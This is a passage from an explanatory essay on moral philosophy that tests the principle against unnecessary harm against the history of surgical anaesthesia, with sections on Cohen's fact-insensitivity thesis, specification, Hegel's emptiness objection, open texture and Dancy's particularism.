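The principle against unnecessary harm may not depend on any further fact. Patients may avoid doctors who hurt them needlessly, for example, but most people would still think needless harm wrong if patients kept coming back. In a world where nobody could be harmed, the principle would forbid nothing, but that would not make it false.

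Cohen's thesis concerns how a person's principles support one another, and he accepts that people need to engage with the facts to arrive at their principles. The thesis is therefore consistent with doctors changing their practice after reading Simpson's figures or the fentanyl trial. It also leaves open whether any ultimate principle is true. But if some are true, no invention could make them false, because an invention changes only facts, and the justification of ultimate principles does not rest on facts.

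However, people in 1840 may have held different fact-insensitive principles from people today. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), a commentary on his later book, quotes him as saying that the thesis applies to anyone's principles, "be they correct or not", as long as she clearly grasps what they are and why she holds them. Tyler Smith's chain might have ended in a principle about female modesty and Simpson's in one about suffering, and neither principle need have rested on a fact. Showing that people in different settings reason back to the same principle requires historical evidence, such as the 1824 letter to *The Lancet* that condemned the avoidable part of a boy's ordeal decades before surgeons had ether.

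### Attempts to break the chain

Ypi (2012) argues that Cohen's explanations may never end. If a fact can support a rule only when a principle explains why, one might ask for another principle to explain why that one applies. Cohen gives two reasons for thinking that the sequence ends: few people believe in an infinite number of principles, and a person whose explanations never ended would not know why she held the principles she did. The second reason is limited to people who know why they hold their principles, so the many people who don't are not counterexamples. da Costa argues in a thesis that Cohen's view survives the regress if explaining something means bringing many claims under a few general ones. On that account, "avoid unnecessary harm" could be the last principle in the sequence because it already covers pain, wounds and infection, and a further principle that covered nothing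 more would explain nothing more.

A similar regress appears in a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise refuses to accept a conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows from the others, then demands another premise for the new inference, and so on. Some of Bertram's readers thought that Cohen was making the tortoise's mistake. In a passage Bertram quotes, Cohen replies that the tortoise was asking what makes an inference valid, while he is asking what makes a fact a reason for a principle, a question that has a last answer.

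Another worry is that the last answer could be empty. If a fact supports a rule, one can always write "if the fact holds, follow the rule" and call the result fact-insensitive, but Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, objects that such a sentence is trivial and explains nothing. "If a safe anaesthetic exists, use it" is an example. It held even in 1840 because it does not depend on whether any anaesthetic exists, but it gives no reason for using one. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* points out that the thesis makes every fundamental principle fact-insensitive without making every fact-insensitive principle fundamental. The anaesthetic chain rests on a principle about sparing patients pain, which also covers sharper knives and gentler hands, rather than on the empty conditional. Kofman accepts that a more general principle like this can explain a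 narrower one.

The political philosopher David Miller thinks Cohen's idea of how facts can support principles is too narrow. According to *Facts principles and global justice* (Go, 2023), Miller agrees that facts cannot entail a moral principle but argues that they can still ground one, either as evidence for it or as something it presupposes. For example, George Wilson's account of losing his foot might convince a reader that surgeons should go to great lengths to prevent such pain. The rule against unnecessary harm arguably presupposes creatures who can be hurt and agents who have a choice.

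Cohen can handle presuppositions more easily than evidence. Drawing on Cohen's discussion of "ought implies can", Bertram suggests that an ultimate principle could include a condition limiting it to worlds where people can act on it. On evidence, Cohen can say that Wilson's account supports a rule only for readers who already think that such suffering matters. That may be right about the structure of their reasons, but some readers surely find the account compelling before they have any general principle in mind.

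*Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* goes further and denies that any moral principle is fact-insensitive. It argues that all moral principles belong to webs of belief and practice that include factual beliefs, and that the fundamental ones are simply the most deeply embedded. Most people are surer that a surgeon today must not saw through a conscious patient's leg than they are of any general principle about harm. But the belief they are surest of need not be the one that explains the others, just as someone can be certain that a bridge will stand without knowing any engineering.

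The philosopher Thomas Pogge's discussion of Cohen in *Cohen to the Rescue* clarifies the fixed-principle view more than it refutes it. Pogge distinguishes principles whose content refers to facts from principles that apply only if certain facts hold, and he thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles of the first kind. The rule against unnecessary harm is of this kind because it refers to the alternatives open to the agent. Ether could therefore change what the rule forbids without changing why anyone should follow it. Pogge also asks whether Cohen's arguments deal with every rival to his *Platonism*, roughly the view that moral principles hold whatever people believe or do.

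One such rival is *constructivism*, the view that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure, such as a fair hypothetical agreement, would produce them. Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the chain has a fact-insensitive end but deny that a constructivist's chain must end in a principle about how to act. Theirs ends in a principle about how to build theories, which is that one should not start from assumptions that go beyond what one can plausibly claim to know. They argue that nobody has compelling proof for or against independent moral facts, so we ought not to assume that there are any. We ought therefore to act on the principles that the procedure delivers, because the procedure is the best way to justify principles without that assumption.

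Cohen's answer is that the procedure itself relies on a moral principle. The best-known such procedure is John Rawls's, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, a design that treats everyone as free and equal. Ronzoni and Valentini reply by imagining people who disagree about how to organise their society and cannot prove one another wrong. One of these people proposes that a man called Rex should decide everything, but the others have no reason to agree, since Rex knows no more about the right answer than they do. Ronzoni and Valentini think equality enters because of what it takes to justify a rule to people, which requires no prior moral belief about human worth. They acknowledge that they have only sketched how such a method could produce principles for action.

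If they are right, "avoid unnecessary harm" is closer to a derived rule that depends on the fact that people are vulnerable and have lives to lead. That would hardly matter in surgery, since no anaesthetic has changed that fact. Their explanation of why cruelty is wrong is a bigger problem. They hold that imposing our views on others is irrational, not intrinsically wrong, but a surgeon who skips the anaesthetic out of spite seems guilty of something worse than bad reasoning.

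### How much a thin principle rules out

Even if the chain of principles ends in one that is free of facts, a surgeon might find that last principle useless. Rossi, in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, argues that fact-free principles cannot reliably guide political judgement. *Political realism and fact-sensitivity* argues that our willingness to endorse a political principle depends on judgements about how it applies, and that these judgements are sensitive to facts. Something similar seems true in medicine, since few people would commit themselves to "avoid unnecessary harm" with no idea of what it would forbid.

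Part of the reply is that surgeons don't need the general principle for everyday guidance. They follow rules derived from it, and return to the principle when the facts change or two rules conflict. Ronzoni and Valentini, whose own view faces the same complaint, offer another reply. They admit that different fair procedures would give different answers to some questions, but they think any plausible one would rule out torturing people for fun. A principle can therefore rule out some acts even if it is too vague to determine what justice requires.

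Under the three conditions given earlier, the rule against unnecessary harm condemns any act that has a gentler, equally effective alternative at no extra cost, even if people agree only that *k*, the largest acceptable extra cost, is not negative. In the invented figures for 1840, the slow amputation breaks the rule whatever the value of *k*, because the fast one costs the same. The modern operation on a conscious patient breaks it only if *k* is at least 3, the extra cost of the anaesthetic. A hospital that set its limit at 2 would not break the rule by operating without anaesthetic.

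The same reasoning applies to the scale of harm. If one operation causes less pain than another and no more injury or risk of death, it does less harm however one weighs pain against risk. Judging by the results of the 1987 trial, giving newborns fentanyl does less harm in this sense, because the babies who received it had a smaller stress response and fewer complications. Chloroform for pulling a tooth reduces the pain but adds a risk of death, so whether it does less harm depends on how one weighs the two. The principle alone does not settle such cases, and Londoners in 1854 were divided over them.

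### A utilitarian version

A fuller principle could supply the missing weights. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö defends *hedonistic utilitarianism*, the view that people should always act to produce the greatest total well-being. In *Negotiating ethics in anaesthesia*, Tännsjö (2005) states the more general utilitarian view that an act is wrong exactly when the person could have done something else with better results. This view needs no separate limit on how much pain, risk or expense is acceptable, because each counts through its effects on well-being.

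An anaesthetic has some chance, *p*, of killing the patient. He would lose an amount of well-being *L* by dying and *d* by having the operation without the drug. If only his well-being counts, giving the drug is better when *d* is greater than *p* × *L*. At the death rate Gurlt found for chloroform, about one in 1,900, the drug is worth giving only if the pain is more than 1/1,900 as bad as death. If a better drug cuts the risk to one in 100,000, much milder pain is enough. *L* also varies between patients, since a girl of fifteen usually has more life to lose than a man of eighty. The principle stays the same throughout, but nobody has an instrument for measuring *d* against *L*, so two utilitarians could still disagree about whether to give the drug for a tooth extraction.

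Tännsjö applies the principle to a patient who insists on a general anaesthetic when the doctor thinks a local one is enough. The patient knows that the general anaesthetic carries a slight risk of death. A local anaesthetic would be best, so the doctor may refuse to provide anything else if that will get the patient to accept one. But the patient might instead refuse the operation, which could be more dangerous than having it under a general anaesthetic. In that case, Tännsjö thinks, the doctor may have to give the patient what he wants.

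Whether it is better for the doctor to refuse to give a general anaesthetic depends on how likely the patient is to accept a local one instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the operation is worth 100 units of well-being under a local anaesthetic and 98 under a general one, and that having no operation is worth 60. Let *q* be the chance that the patient gives in to a final refusal. Refusing is better if 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) is more than 98, which means that the doctor must be over 95% sure that the patient will give in.

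The other moral theories that Tännsjö considers give different answers. According to *deontology*, which prohibits certain kinds of action outright, the doctor can refuse to risk the patient's life unnecessarily, and if the patient then turns down the operation, the doctor has done nothing wrong. A theory of *negative rights*, which protect people from interference but give them no claim to help, permits whatever the doctor and patient freely agree to. Tännsjö finds the utilitarian answer the most plausible, but his main point is that the choice of theory matters in an ordinary clinical case.

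The theories sometimes agree. Tännsjö also considers a terminally ill patient who wants doctors to sedate her deeply before they disconnect her ventilator, so that she will not be awake if she suffocates. He thinks all three theories would permit this. He rejects the suggestion that she should be brave enough to stay conscious, because nobody requires patients to undergo surgery awake and he sees no moral difference between her case and an operation. If he is right, the reasoning behind surgical anaesthesia applies, with no change of principle, to sedation before disconnecting a ventilator, a machine that surgeons did not have in 1840.

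The patient who insists on a general anaesthetic is a harder case for the fixed-principle view. A deontologist and a utilitarian could agree about the drugs, the death rates and the patient's stubbornness, yet the deontologist would call the risk of a general anaesthetic unnecessary and the utilitarian might call it necessary. Each would be applying a fixed principle to the same facts, so further discoveries about anaesthetics would not settle which principle to apply.

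## The view that a principle is incomplete until a practice specifies it

Hospitals have routines for deciding when to offer a general anaesthetic and how much risk to accept for the sake of comfort, even though deontologists and utilitarians still disagree. On the fixed-principle view, these routines only apply the rule against unnecessary harm, while a rival view holds that they also complete it. On the rival view, the words "avoid unnecessary harm" leave some questions open, and until a practice such as surgery settles them, the rule does not determine what to do in many disputed cases.

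### What a full list of options leaves open

Suppose a surgeon had a complete list of everything she could do for a patient, with each operation's chance of survival, hours of pain, scarring, lasting disability and price, and that no later discovery would correct it. She still could not tell from the list which harms were unnecessary.

The rule against unnecessary harm does not specify what an operation is for, so someone has to decide that before the rule can be applied. Surgery on a damaged hand may aim to make it grip well or look normal, and the gentlest way to achieve one may be useless for the other.

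She would also need a way to compare different kinds of harm. In *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, DeGrazia and Millum mention an operation that saves a patient's sight but leaves an ugly scar. They think that comparing the outcomes with and without the operation still captures what matters, and here it does, because nearly everyone would accept the scar. But if another operation left no scar and added a 1 in 5,000 chance of blindness, the comparison would measure both differences exactly and the surgeon still wouldn't know how bad a scar must be to justify that risk. The list similarly lacks a limit on acceptable extra cost.

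In practice, asking the patient settles many cases, and her preferences are facts that could go on the list. But this relies on a further rule, that the patient's own preferences decide, which is not among the facts. The surgeons who withheld chloroform in London in 1854 could have known exactly what each patient wanted and still thought that the decision belonged to the surgeon. A patient's preferences also can't settle how much a hospital should spend on her, since other people bear that cost.

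Surgeons get their answers largely from their training and the conventions of their speciality. In *More Process, Less Principles*, a paper on how hospitals should decide whether to use robots and AI, Palmer and Schwan trace the idea that a practice has its own goods back to Aristotle. Good medicine depends on health, just as good shipbuilding depends on what makes a good ship. That excludes some ends, such as finishing early for lunch. But Palmer and Schwan point out that abstract values stay ambiguous and unranked even within medicine. A hand surgeon can't tell from "promote health" whether to favour grip or appearance, so the finer answers have to come from a more local source than the purpose of medicine.

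### Specification, deduction and weighing

The philosopher Henry Richardson named this way of completing a rule *specification* in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). Furlan (2024) explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that it was meant to improve on two older methods.

One way to apply the general rule to a case is deduction, which yields derived rules such as "use an anaesthetic". Deduction can't settle whether a dentist in 1854 should use chloroform, because the general rule sets no level of acceptable risk. Another way is weighing, which means judging which consideration matters more in the case as a whole. Weighing always produces an answer, but Richardson complains of "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". If a dentist feels that the pain matters more and a surgeon feels that the risk does, neither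 has much further argument to offer the other.

Specification rewrites the rule for the kind of case at hand. In Furlan's account, Richardson sets three conditions for a specific rule to count as a specification of a general one:

- Treating both rules as if they had no exceptions, whatever satisfies the specific rule also satisfies the general one.
- The specific rule adds substance, such as who should act, when, by what means or for what end. Carving out an exception is not enough.
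- What it adds is relevant to the general rule.

One attempt to specify the rule against unnecessary harm is "When pulling a tooth, spare the patient pain by any means that does not endanger life." It adds an occasion and a limit on the means. "Avoid unnecessary harm, except to prisoners" fails the second condition, and a clause about the day of the week would fail the third. Nobody could deduce the limit on endangering life from the general rule and the death rates. But the result is a stated rule that other dentists can follow or dispute, unlike a private act of weighing. Richardson expects that people who have specified their rules well enough for a situation will often see what to do just by inspecting those rules.

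But a different rule seems to meet the conditions equally well: "When pulling a tooth, spare the patient pain by any means whose risks she understands and accepts." The first rule gives roughly the verdict that *The Lancet*'s editors reached in the 1850s, and the second gives roughly that of the Londoners who kept paying for chloroform. Furlan objects that Richardson's supporters need a way to compare rival specifications and have not yet fully worked one out.

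Weighing may return here. Beauchamp and Childress relied on it in the early editions of their textbook, and when they later adopted specification, they kept weighing for the conflicts that remained. Beauchamp also appeals to coherence: people should adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. This appeal has some force, since a surgeon who refuses chloroform for a tooth but gives it for an equally painful and brief operation on a toe owes his patients an explanation. But either version of the tooth rule could belong to a coherent set of principles and judgments.

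Furlan also doubts that a specification can both preserve and change the content of the original rule, as Richardson wants. Ordinary contracts suggest that it sometimes can. If a contract promises delivery in April and the parties later specify the 10th, a supplier who delivers on the 10th has kept the original promise. Furlan's doubt is stronger when a specification settles a conflict by narrowing one of the rules. When "respect patients' choices" becomes "respect competent patients' choices", a confused man who refuses surgery loses a claim that the first wording gave him, and the new wording gives no reason for the loss.

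### Removing the breast or only the tumour

Surgeons can treat many early breast cancers with either a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, or a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and a rim of tissue around it. Radiotherapy usually follows a lumpectomy. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons removed the whole breast, and often the chest muscle beneath it, because they believed that removing more tissue saved lives. Long-term trials then found that women with early cancers lived about as long after a lumpectomy. The fixed-principle view can easily account for this as a change of facts, but equal survival is not enough to make mastectomy an unnecessary harm.

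In an invented example, 90% of women with a small breast tumour are alive ten years after treatment, whether they have a lumpectomy with radiotherapy or a mastectomy. The cancer returns in the same breast in 8% of women after lumpectomy and radiotherapy, and at the same site in 2% after mastectomy. The table shows how a surgeon might get from "avoid unnecessary harm" to a verdict.

| Step | What the surgeon finds or decides | Do facts alone fix it? |
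|---|---|---|
| 1 | The end is a long life, not complete freedom from worry about that breast | No |
| 2 | Survival is 90% after either operation | Yes |
| 3 | A gap in survival of under two percentage points would count as no difference | No |
| 4 | Losing a breast is a harm even to a woman who will never breastfeed | No |
| 5 | The cancer returns locally in 8% of women after lumpectomy and 2% after mastectomy | Yes |
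| 6 | Losing the breast is so many times worse than radiotherapy, or than a local recurrence | No |
| 7 | The patient's own comparison of these harms is the one that counts | No |
| 8 | The health service should pay for radiotherapy up to a certain price | No |
| 9 | Mastectomy would, or would not, do this woman unnecessary harm | Follows from steps 1 to 8 |

Step 3 is easy to overlook because it looks like a technicality. No trial can show that two survival rates are exactly equal, so researchers decide in advance how large a difference they will tolerate. In the cervical cancer trial, the margin was 7.2 percentage points, which a patient might consider large.

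Step 6 can reverse the verdict. Let *m* be the harm of losing the breast, *t* the harm of radiotherapy and *r* the harm of a local recurrence, leaving out any effect on survival, which already counts under the end. The expected harm of mastectomy is *m* + 0.02*r*, and that of lumpectomy is *t* + 0.08*r*. Lumpectomy does less harm only if *m* is greater than *t* + 0.06*r*. Suppose two women with the same tumour and the same surgeon both put *t* at 10 and *r* at 100, so the threshold is 16. One of them puts *m* at 40, so mastectomy would do her 24 units of unnecessary harm, provided radiotherapy is affordable. The other puts *m* at 5, so lumpectomy would do her 11 units more harm than mastectomy.

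Together, the additions roughly require surgeons choosing between two operations with nearly the same survival to use the one the patient considers less harmful, within what the health service can afford. A surgeon in 1930 could have fully accepted "avoid unnecessary harm" while rejecting most of those additions.

A defender of the fixed principle might object that steps 4 and 6 are matters of fact, since they concern how badly each woman's life would go. This objection is serious, and it depends on whether such facts exist when nobody can measure them. It applies less easily to steps 3 and 8, where someone has to draw a line.

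### Hegel's charge of emptiness

In the breast example, practice completes a rule that already had some content. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel criticized Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy more broadly. Under Kant's best-known test, a person must be able to will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same policy. Hegel replied in *Hegel’s Philosophy of Right* that "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something". He argued that a world without property contains no contradiction, so theft contradicts something only for people who already accept that property should exist. He therefore called duty for duty's sake an "empty formalism", whose content had to come from ethical life, his term for the institutions and customs of an actual society. According to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), Hermann Andreas Pistorius had already made this objection in a 1786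 review of Kant.

*Empty, Useless, and Dangerous* (Freyenhagen 2011) reviews the replies open to Kantians, using Kant's example of a man who holds a deposit whose owner has died without leaving a record of it. If everyone kept such deposits, nobody would make them. Kantians say this is enough to condemn keeping the money, whether or not property is a good institution, because the man is relying on an institution that his policy would destroy. Hegelians answer that a test for free-riding can give wrong results when an institution is unjust. Not everyone can sit at the front of a bus, so a policy of always sitting there fails the test, yet Rosa Parks did no wrong by sitting where the segregation laws forbade her to.

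The rule against unnecessary harm is not empty in quite Hegel's sense, since it at least mentions harm. It is closer to the duty to promote welfare, which, along with the duty to do what is right, is one of the two general answers Hegel allowed at this stage. The objection would be that the rule has too little content for a surgeon to act on.

Kantians have a better answer to that complaint than the deposit example suggests. Freyenhagen explains that Kant also derives a requirement to treat people's capacity for rational choice as an end in itself, and a duty to promote other people's ends where those are morally permissible. On this reasoning, step 7 in the table is more than a custom of modern surgery. The patient's own comparison counted in 1840 as much as it does now, because she is a person with ends of her own.

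How much a surgeon must explain to a patient, and what counts as the patient's agreement, would still vary. Hegelians point out that respect for a person meant something different in twelfth-century Japan than it means in modern Sweden, and they ask in what sense it is still one duty. Kantians reply that the duty is the same and only its application varies. They add that without a common standard, people would have no rational grounds for preferring one society's practices to another's.

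A second difficulty, which does not depend on how much duties vary, is that Kant's test gives different results for different descriptions of the same act. A surgeon who sincerely thought of mastectomy as "removing diseased tissue" could test that policy without ever considering the breast. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman accepts that people must first learn, through upbringing and education, which features of a situation matter morally. The test then depends partly on practice, although it was supposed to be independent of it. Freyenhagen concludes that the two camps differ only in some of Kant's optimism about unaided reason, which even Kantians seem to have given up.

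### Missing content or missing knowledge

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a rule that is hard to apply has a gap in it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard example was the rule "No vehicles in the park". Bix (1991) explains that for Hart such rules have a core of plain meaning, which here clearly covers a lorry, and a "penumbra" of less certain cases, such as roller skates. In the penumbra, there are reasons for and against using the word "vehicle" and, in Hart's phrase, "no firm convention or general agreement dictates its use", so an official must use discretion.

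Hart took the term *open texture* from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. According to Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann introduced the term in a 1945 paper and thought that most empirical concepts had open texture. One of his examples was a cat that grew to a gigantic size. People who use the word "cat" competently have never settled whether it would apply to such an animal. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that no set of rules can cover every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all. A council can add roller skates to its notice, for example, but not a machine that nobody has imagined. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* argues that more accurate rules can remove ordinary vagueness but not open texture.

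New medical tools produce cases of this kind. The people who framed the Catholic rule against drunkenness had no reason to consider a doctor who could put a man to sleep and wake him an hour later. When O'Donnell excluded modern anaesthesia from that rule, he may have been discovering what the rule had always implied or settling something it left open.

Waismann's idea supports the second reading. *Open Texture and Analyticity* says that whether the word applies in a new case "has not been determined", which is different from being unknown. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin resisted applying this idea to law. He thought people could share a concept such as fairness while disagreeing about the best conception of it, and that a judge in a hard case should look for the right answer instead of making one up. A dissertation, *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics*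 (1982), argues in reply that Dworkin's distinction between concept and conception cannot eliminate judicial discretion.

Difficulty in applying the principle doesn't by itself show which side is right. The uncertainty about the long incision for cervical cancer came from a lack of evidence, which a trial largely supplied. No trial could determine how much pain is as bad as a one-in-2,000 risk of death, but a utilitarian such as Tännsjö can say that an answer exists even if nobody can measure it.

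The better argument that the principle is incomplete comes from exact limits. It is easy to believe that a shortfall of 50 points would be too large, but hard to believe that some undiscovered moral truth makes 7.2 points acceptable and 7.3 unacceptable. The general rule seems to exclude the extremes and leave a range within which a practice has to set the limit. Utilitarians can avoid this conclusion by treating every such limit as a rough guide to the act with the best results, but they must then hold that some exact amount of pain is as bad as a death. Cohen's argument does not help decide the matter, since a principle that rests on no facts could still be incomplete.

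Richardson later defended a view of this sort in *Articulating the moral community* (2018). He holds that there are "zones of objective indeterminacy", within which the community of all persons has the authority to introduce new moral norms that further specify the existing ones. But he also said, in a talk summarised in the Berkley Center's *Henry Richardson’s Presentation to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, that everyone might agree about an objective moral norm and still be wrong. If he is right, surgeons who agreed in 1980 that newborns could do without anaesthetic were mistaken about a case the rule already covered, rather than filling a gap in it.

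### When two sound practices differ

If the rule leaves a range open, two good hospitals could complete it differently. Suppose one accepts a survival rate up to two percentage points lower for a gentler operation, and the other accepts only one point. A woman whose treatment options differ by a point and a half would get different advice from each.

A principle's incompleteness need not be a defect. People drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others, and both practices satisfy the rule against causing collisions. The view does not amount to relativism either, because the same general rule applies to both hospitals, and any surgeon who skips the anaesthetic out of spite violates it, whatever his colleagues think. Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that a judgment is not arbitrary as long as it stays within what the principles demand, even when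 one principle overrides another.

Practices with different ends can differ much more in how they specify a principle. Palmer and Schwan describe how the United States Department of Defense requires its AI systems to be "equitable", meaning that they should avoid unintended bias that could harm people by accident. The department avoids the AI field's usual word, "fairness", because "fights should not be fair". This choice makes sense given the purpose of an army, but it will reassure only people who accept that purpose.

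Unlike the choice of which side of the road to drive on, which disadvantages hardly anyone, a hospital's policy can leave some patients worse off. A woman who badly wants to keep her breast, for example, is worse off if her hospital routinely recommends mastectomy and the next one does not. Letting the patient decide removes much of this problem, because both hospitals would then give her the operation she prefers. Palmer and Schwan would also involve patients and carers when a hospital decides how to interpret its values, within the limits of the law and professional codes.

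Neither measure helps when the disagreement is about how much to spend. Two health services with equal budgets may set different limits on what they will pay for radiotherapy, and under the stricter limit some women will lose a breast that they could have kept under the other. If both limits fall within the range that the general rule leaves open, those women have been unlucky, but they cannot claim under the rule that the stricter service harmed them unnecessarily.

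## The view that there is no general principle to complete

Particularists think a good surgeon could do without the rule against unnecessary harm. Two hospitals that set different limits on cost or survival, by contrast, both start from the rule and disagree about how to complete it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, describes two versions of particularism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. On the bolder version, there are no defensible moral principles. On the more cautious one, which he suggests may be the strongest anyone can defend, there may be some, but sound moral judgement does not depend on them. Particularists regard principles as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

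Particularism therefore goes further than the claim that principles leave some questions open. *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Elizabeth Anscombe, who was certainly not a particularist, also denied that principles settle every ethical question.

John McDowell, who inspired many particularists but tends not to use the label, describes a good moral judge as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way" rather than one who applies principles (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). People learn to see this way through upbringing and experience. On this account, a good surgeon sees that she should stop hurting a patient much as she sees that a wound is infected.

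Moral principles could exist even if moral judgment is like seeing. A fluent speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. But *generalists*, who think morality is best understood through principles, need to explain why principles matter so much if good judges rarely consult them.

### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's main argument rests on *holism about reasons*, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, collects some of his examples. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from a library. An act's causing pain is normally a reason against it, but if every right action pains Satan, that is no reason to stop acting rightly.

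Dancy thinks reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red to me, that is usually a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same look is a reason to believe it is blue. He finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic.

Margaret Little, a holist, holds that any feature can matter morally given a rich enough story, even the colour of someone's shoelaces. This could imply that shoelace colour has the same moral status as pain, but Little and her co-author Mark Lance accept that a wise person knows the two are deeply different. They answer that pain counts against an act in normal conditions, and that people understand the exceptions by comparing them with the normal case. That sounds rather like a principle with a list of exceptions. *Ethics without reasons?*, a paper on Dancy's book, argues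 that any plausible particularism built on his strong form of holism will end up close to generalism.

Dancy also distinguishes the different ways in which a fact can bear on what someone should do. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, discusses these examples:

- **A reason** counts for or against an act. If a woman is in trouble and needs help, that is a reason to help her.
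- **An intensifier** strengthens a reason without being one. If I am the only other person around, I have a stronger reason to help her, but my being there alone would be no reason to do anything if she were fine. An *attenuator* weakens a reason, as when the trouble is all her own fault.
- **An enabler** allows another fact to be a reason. My promise is a reason to do what I promised only if I did not make it under duress and am able to keep it. A *disabler*, such as duress, stops a fact from being a reason.

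### What the anaesthetic does

The existence of an anaesthetic is not by itself a reason against operating without one. It is no reason, for example, when the operation is on a patient's leg and he has no feeling in it and would rather stay awake.

In 1840, when nobody could prevent the pain of surgery, people plainly treated it as a reason against operating. Surgeons hurried to shorten it, and some patients refused surgery because of it, though the danger to the patient's life usually counted for more. The ability to prevent pain is therefore not an enabler, meaning a condition that must be met before the pain counts against the operation at all.

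Calling the availability of anaesthetic an intensifier doesn't help much either. An amputation without anaesthetic hurts about as much now as it did before anaesthetics existed. The pain may be worse when the patient knows that somebody could have prevented it, but a small difference in pain could hardly turn a surgeon's ordinary work into an outrage.

The larger change is in the reason for operating on a conscious patient. In 1840 the danger to the patient's life was a reason to amputate while he was awake, because nobody knew another way. In a modern hospital, the danger is still a reason to amputate, but not to keep him awake. In Dancy's terms, the anaesthetic disables the old justification for the conscious operation, so nothing is left to outweigh the pain.

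The answer is different if the act is giving the anaesthetic. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) call the ability to do something a *global enabler*, because no fact can be a reason for someone to do what she cannot do, yet her ability is not part of the reason. A patient's pain could not be a reason for a surgeon in 1840 to give an anaesthetic, because the surgeon did not have one. Today the drug is available, which enables the pain to be a reason to give it.

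The history of anaesthesia is weak evidence for holism, since pain was a reason against cutting a conscious patient both before and after ether. Particularists need cases in which pain counts in favour of an act. Lance and Little suggest the pain that forms part of an athletic achievement. The pain of childbirth would be another example if Tyler Smith had been right about its benefits.

These labels may also matter less than Dancy thinks. McKeever and Ridge argue that requiring an enabler and requiring the absence of a disabler are two descriptions of the same thing. One could equally say that the *lack* of an anaesthetic in 1840 enabled the danger to the patient's life to justify operating while the patient was conscious. Vorobej is friendlier to Dancy's view but also thinks Dancy has too many categories. Vorobej counts some enablers, intensifiers and attenuators as reasons themselves, and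 treats the rest as a single kind of fact, one that is irrelevant alone but changes how much support another fact gives.

### Whether "unnecessary" absorbs the exceptions

A generalist can accept that pain sometimes counts in favour of an act, because the rule forbids only unnecessary harm. A runner cannot finish a marathon without some pain, so that pain is necessary and the rule does not forbid it. A feature such as pain can therefore vary in importance while the principle stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant as a precedent, since he arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with his basic moral law.

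Dancy's opponents can respond to his other examples in a similar way. They say that the full reason for keeping a promise is that I *freely* promised, and that this reason never counts against keeping it. Dancy replies that such additions will multiply until the reason includes almost every feature of the situation, which would make any principle based on it useless. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* answers that it is hard to think of more than three or four additions for any of his cases. The rule against unnecessary harm, in the form given earlier, has only three conditions, about the end, the harm and the cost.

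Those conditions do not cover every exception, though. Suppose a doctor can treat an injured man in two equally good ways, and one of them pains Satan more. If Satan's pain is a harm, the rule requires the doctor to choose the other treatment. Anyone who agrees with Dancy that Satan's pain counts for nothing will have to add a condition that whoever is harmed must be innocent.

A longer rule might hold without exception. A *Philosophical Quarterly* review of Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* mentions one candidate, that an act's "causing unnecessary pain to unwilling innocents" always counts against it. *Ethics without reasons?* offers a simpler one, that causing suffering to a creature without reason always counts against an act. This avoids some of the usual exceptions, because an animal cannot deserve its pain or choose it in order to achieve something.

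According to the *Philosophical Quarterly* review, Dancy accepts that a few reasons may always count for an act or always count against it, but he thinks moral thought would be possible without such reasons. The cautious version of particularism could therefore be true even if the rule against unnecessary harm held in every case.

### Whether the rescued rule is trivial

A particularist can also object that the generalist has saved the rule by making it trivial. If the generalist redefines "unnecessary" to exclude every harm that turns out to be justified, the rule amounts to little more than "avoid harm that you should avoid", which nobody disputes but which doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

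The objection is right about some cases. If an "acceptable" extra burden just means one that the surgeon ought to accept, the rule tells her to use chloroform for a tooth if she ought to use it. Both sides in London in 1854 could have agreed with that. Specification would give "acceptable" a more definite meaning, but a particularist will say that the surgeon's judgement then comes from the addition and depends little on the general rule.

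But the two rules are not equivalent. The poisoner who chooses the gentlest effective poison does harm that he should avoid, even though all of it is necessary for his end. The rule against unnecessary harm is also more specific, because it directs people to consider whether a gentler act would have achieved as much. In the case of the boy with the bladder stone, the surgeons could have stopped searching without sacrificing anything, so nobody had to decide first how much sacrifice was acceptable.

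A rule can guide people on what to look for even when it leaves a lot to judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Onora O'Neill's example of a rule that teachers must set work appropriate to their students' abilities. To follow it, a teacher has to find out what her students can do, though she must still judge how hard an essay question should be.

A particularist might answer that the rule is clear only where people could already see what was wrong. That seems fair for the boy in 1824, whose screams made his suffering obvious. It is less convincing when a new tool creates an option that nobody has judged before.

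### How people judge something new

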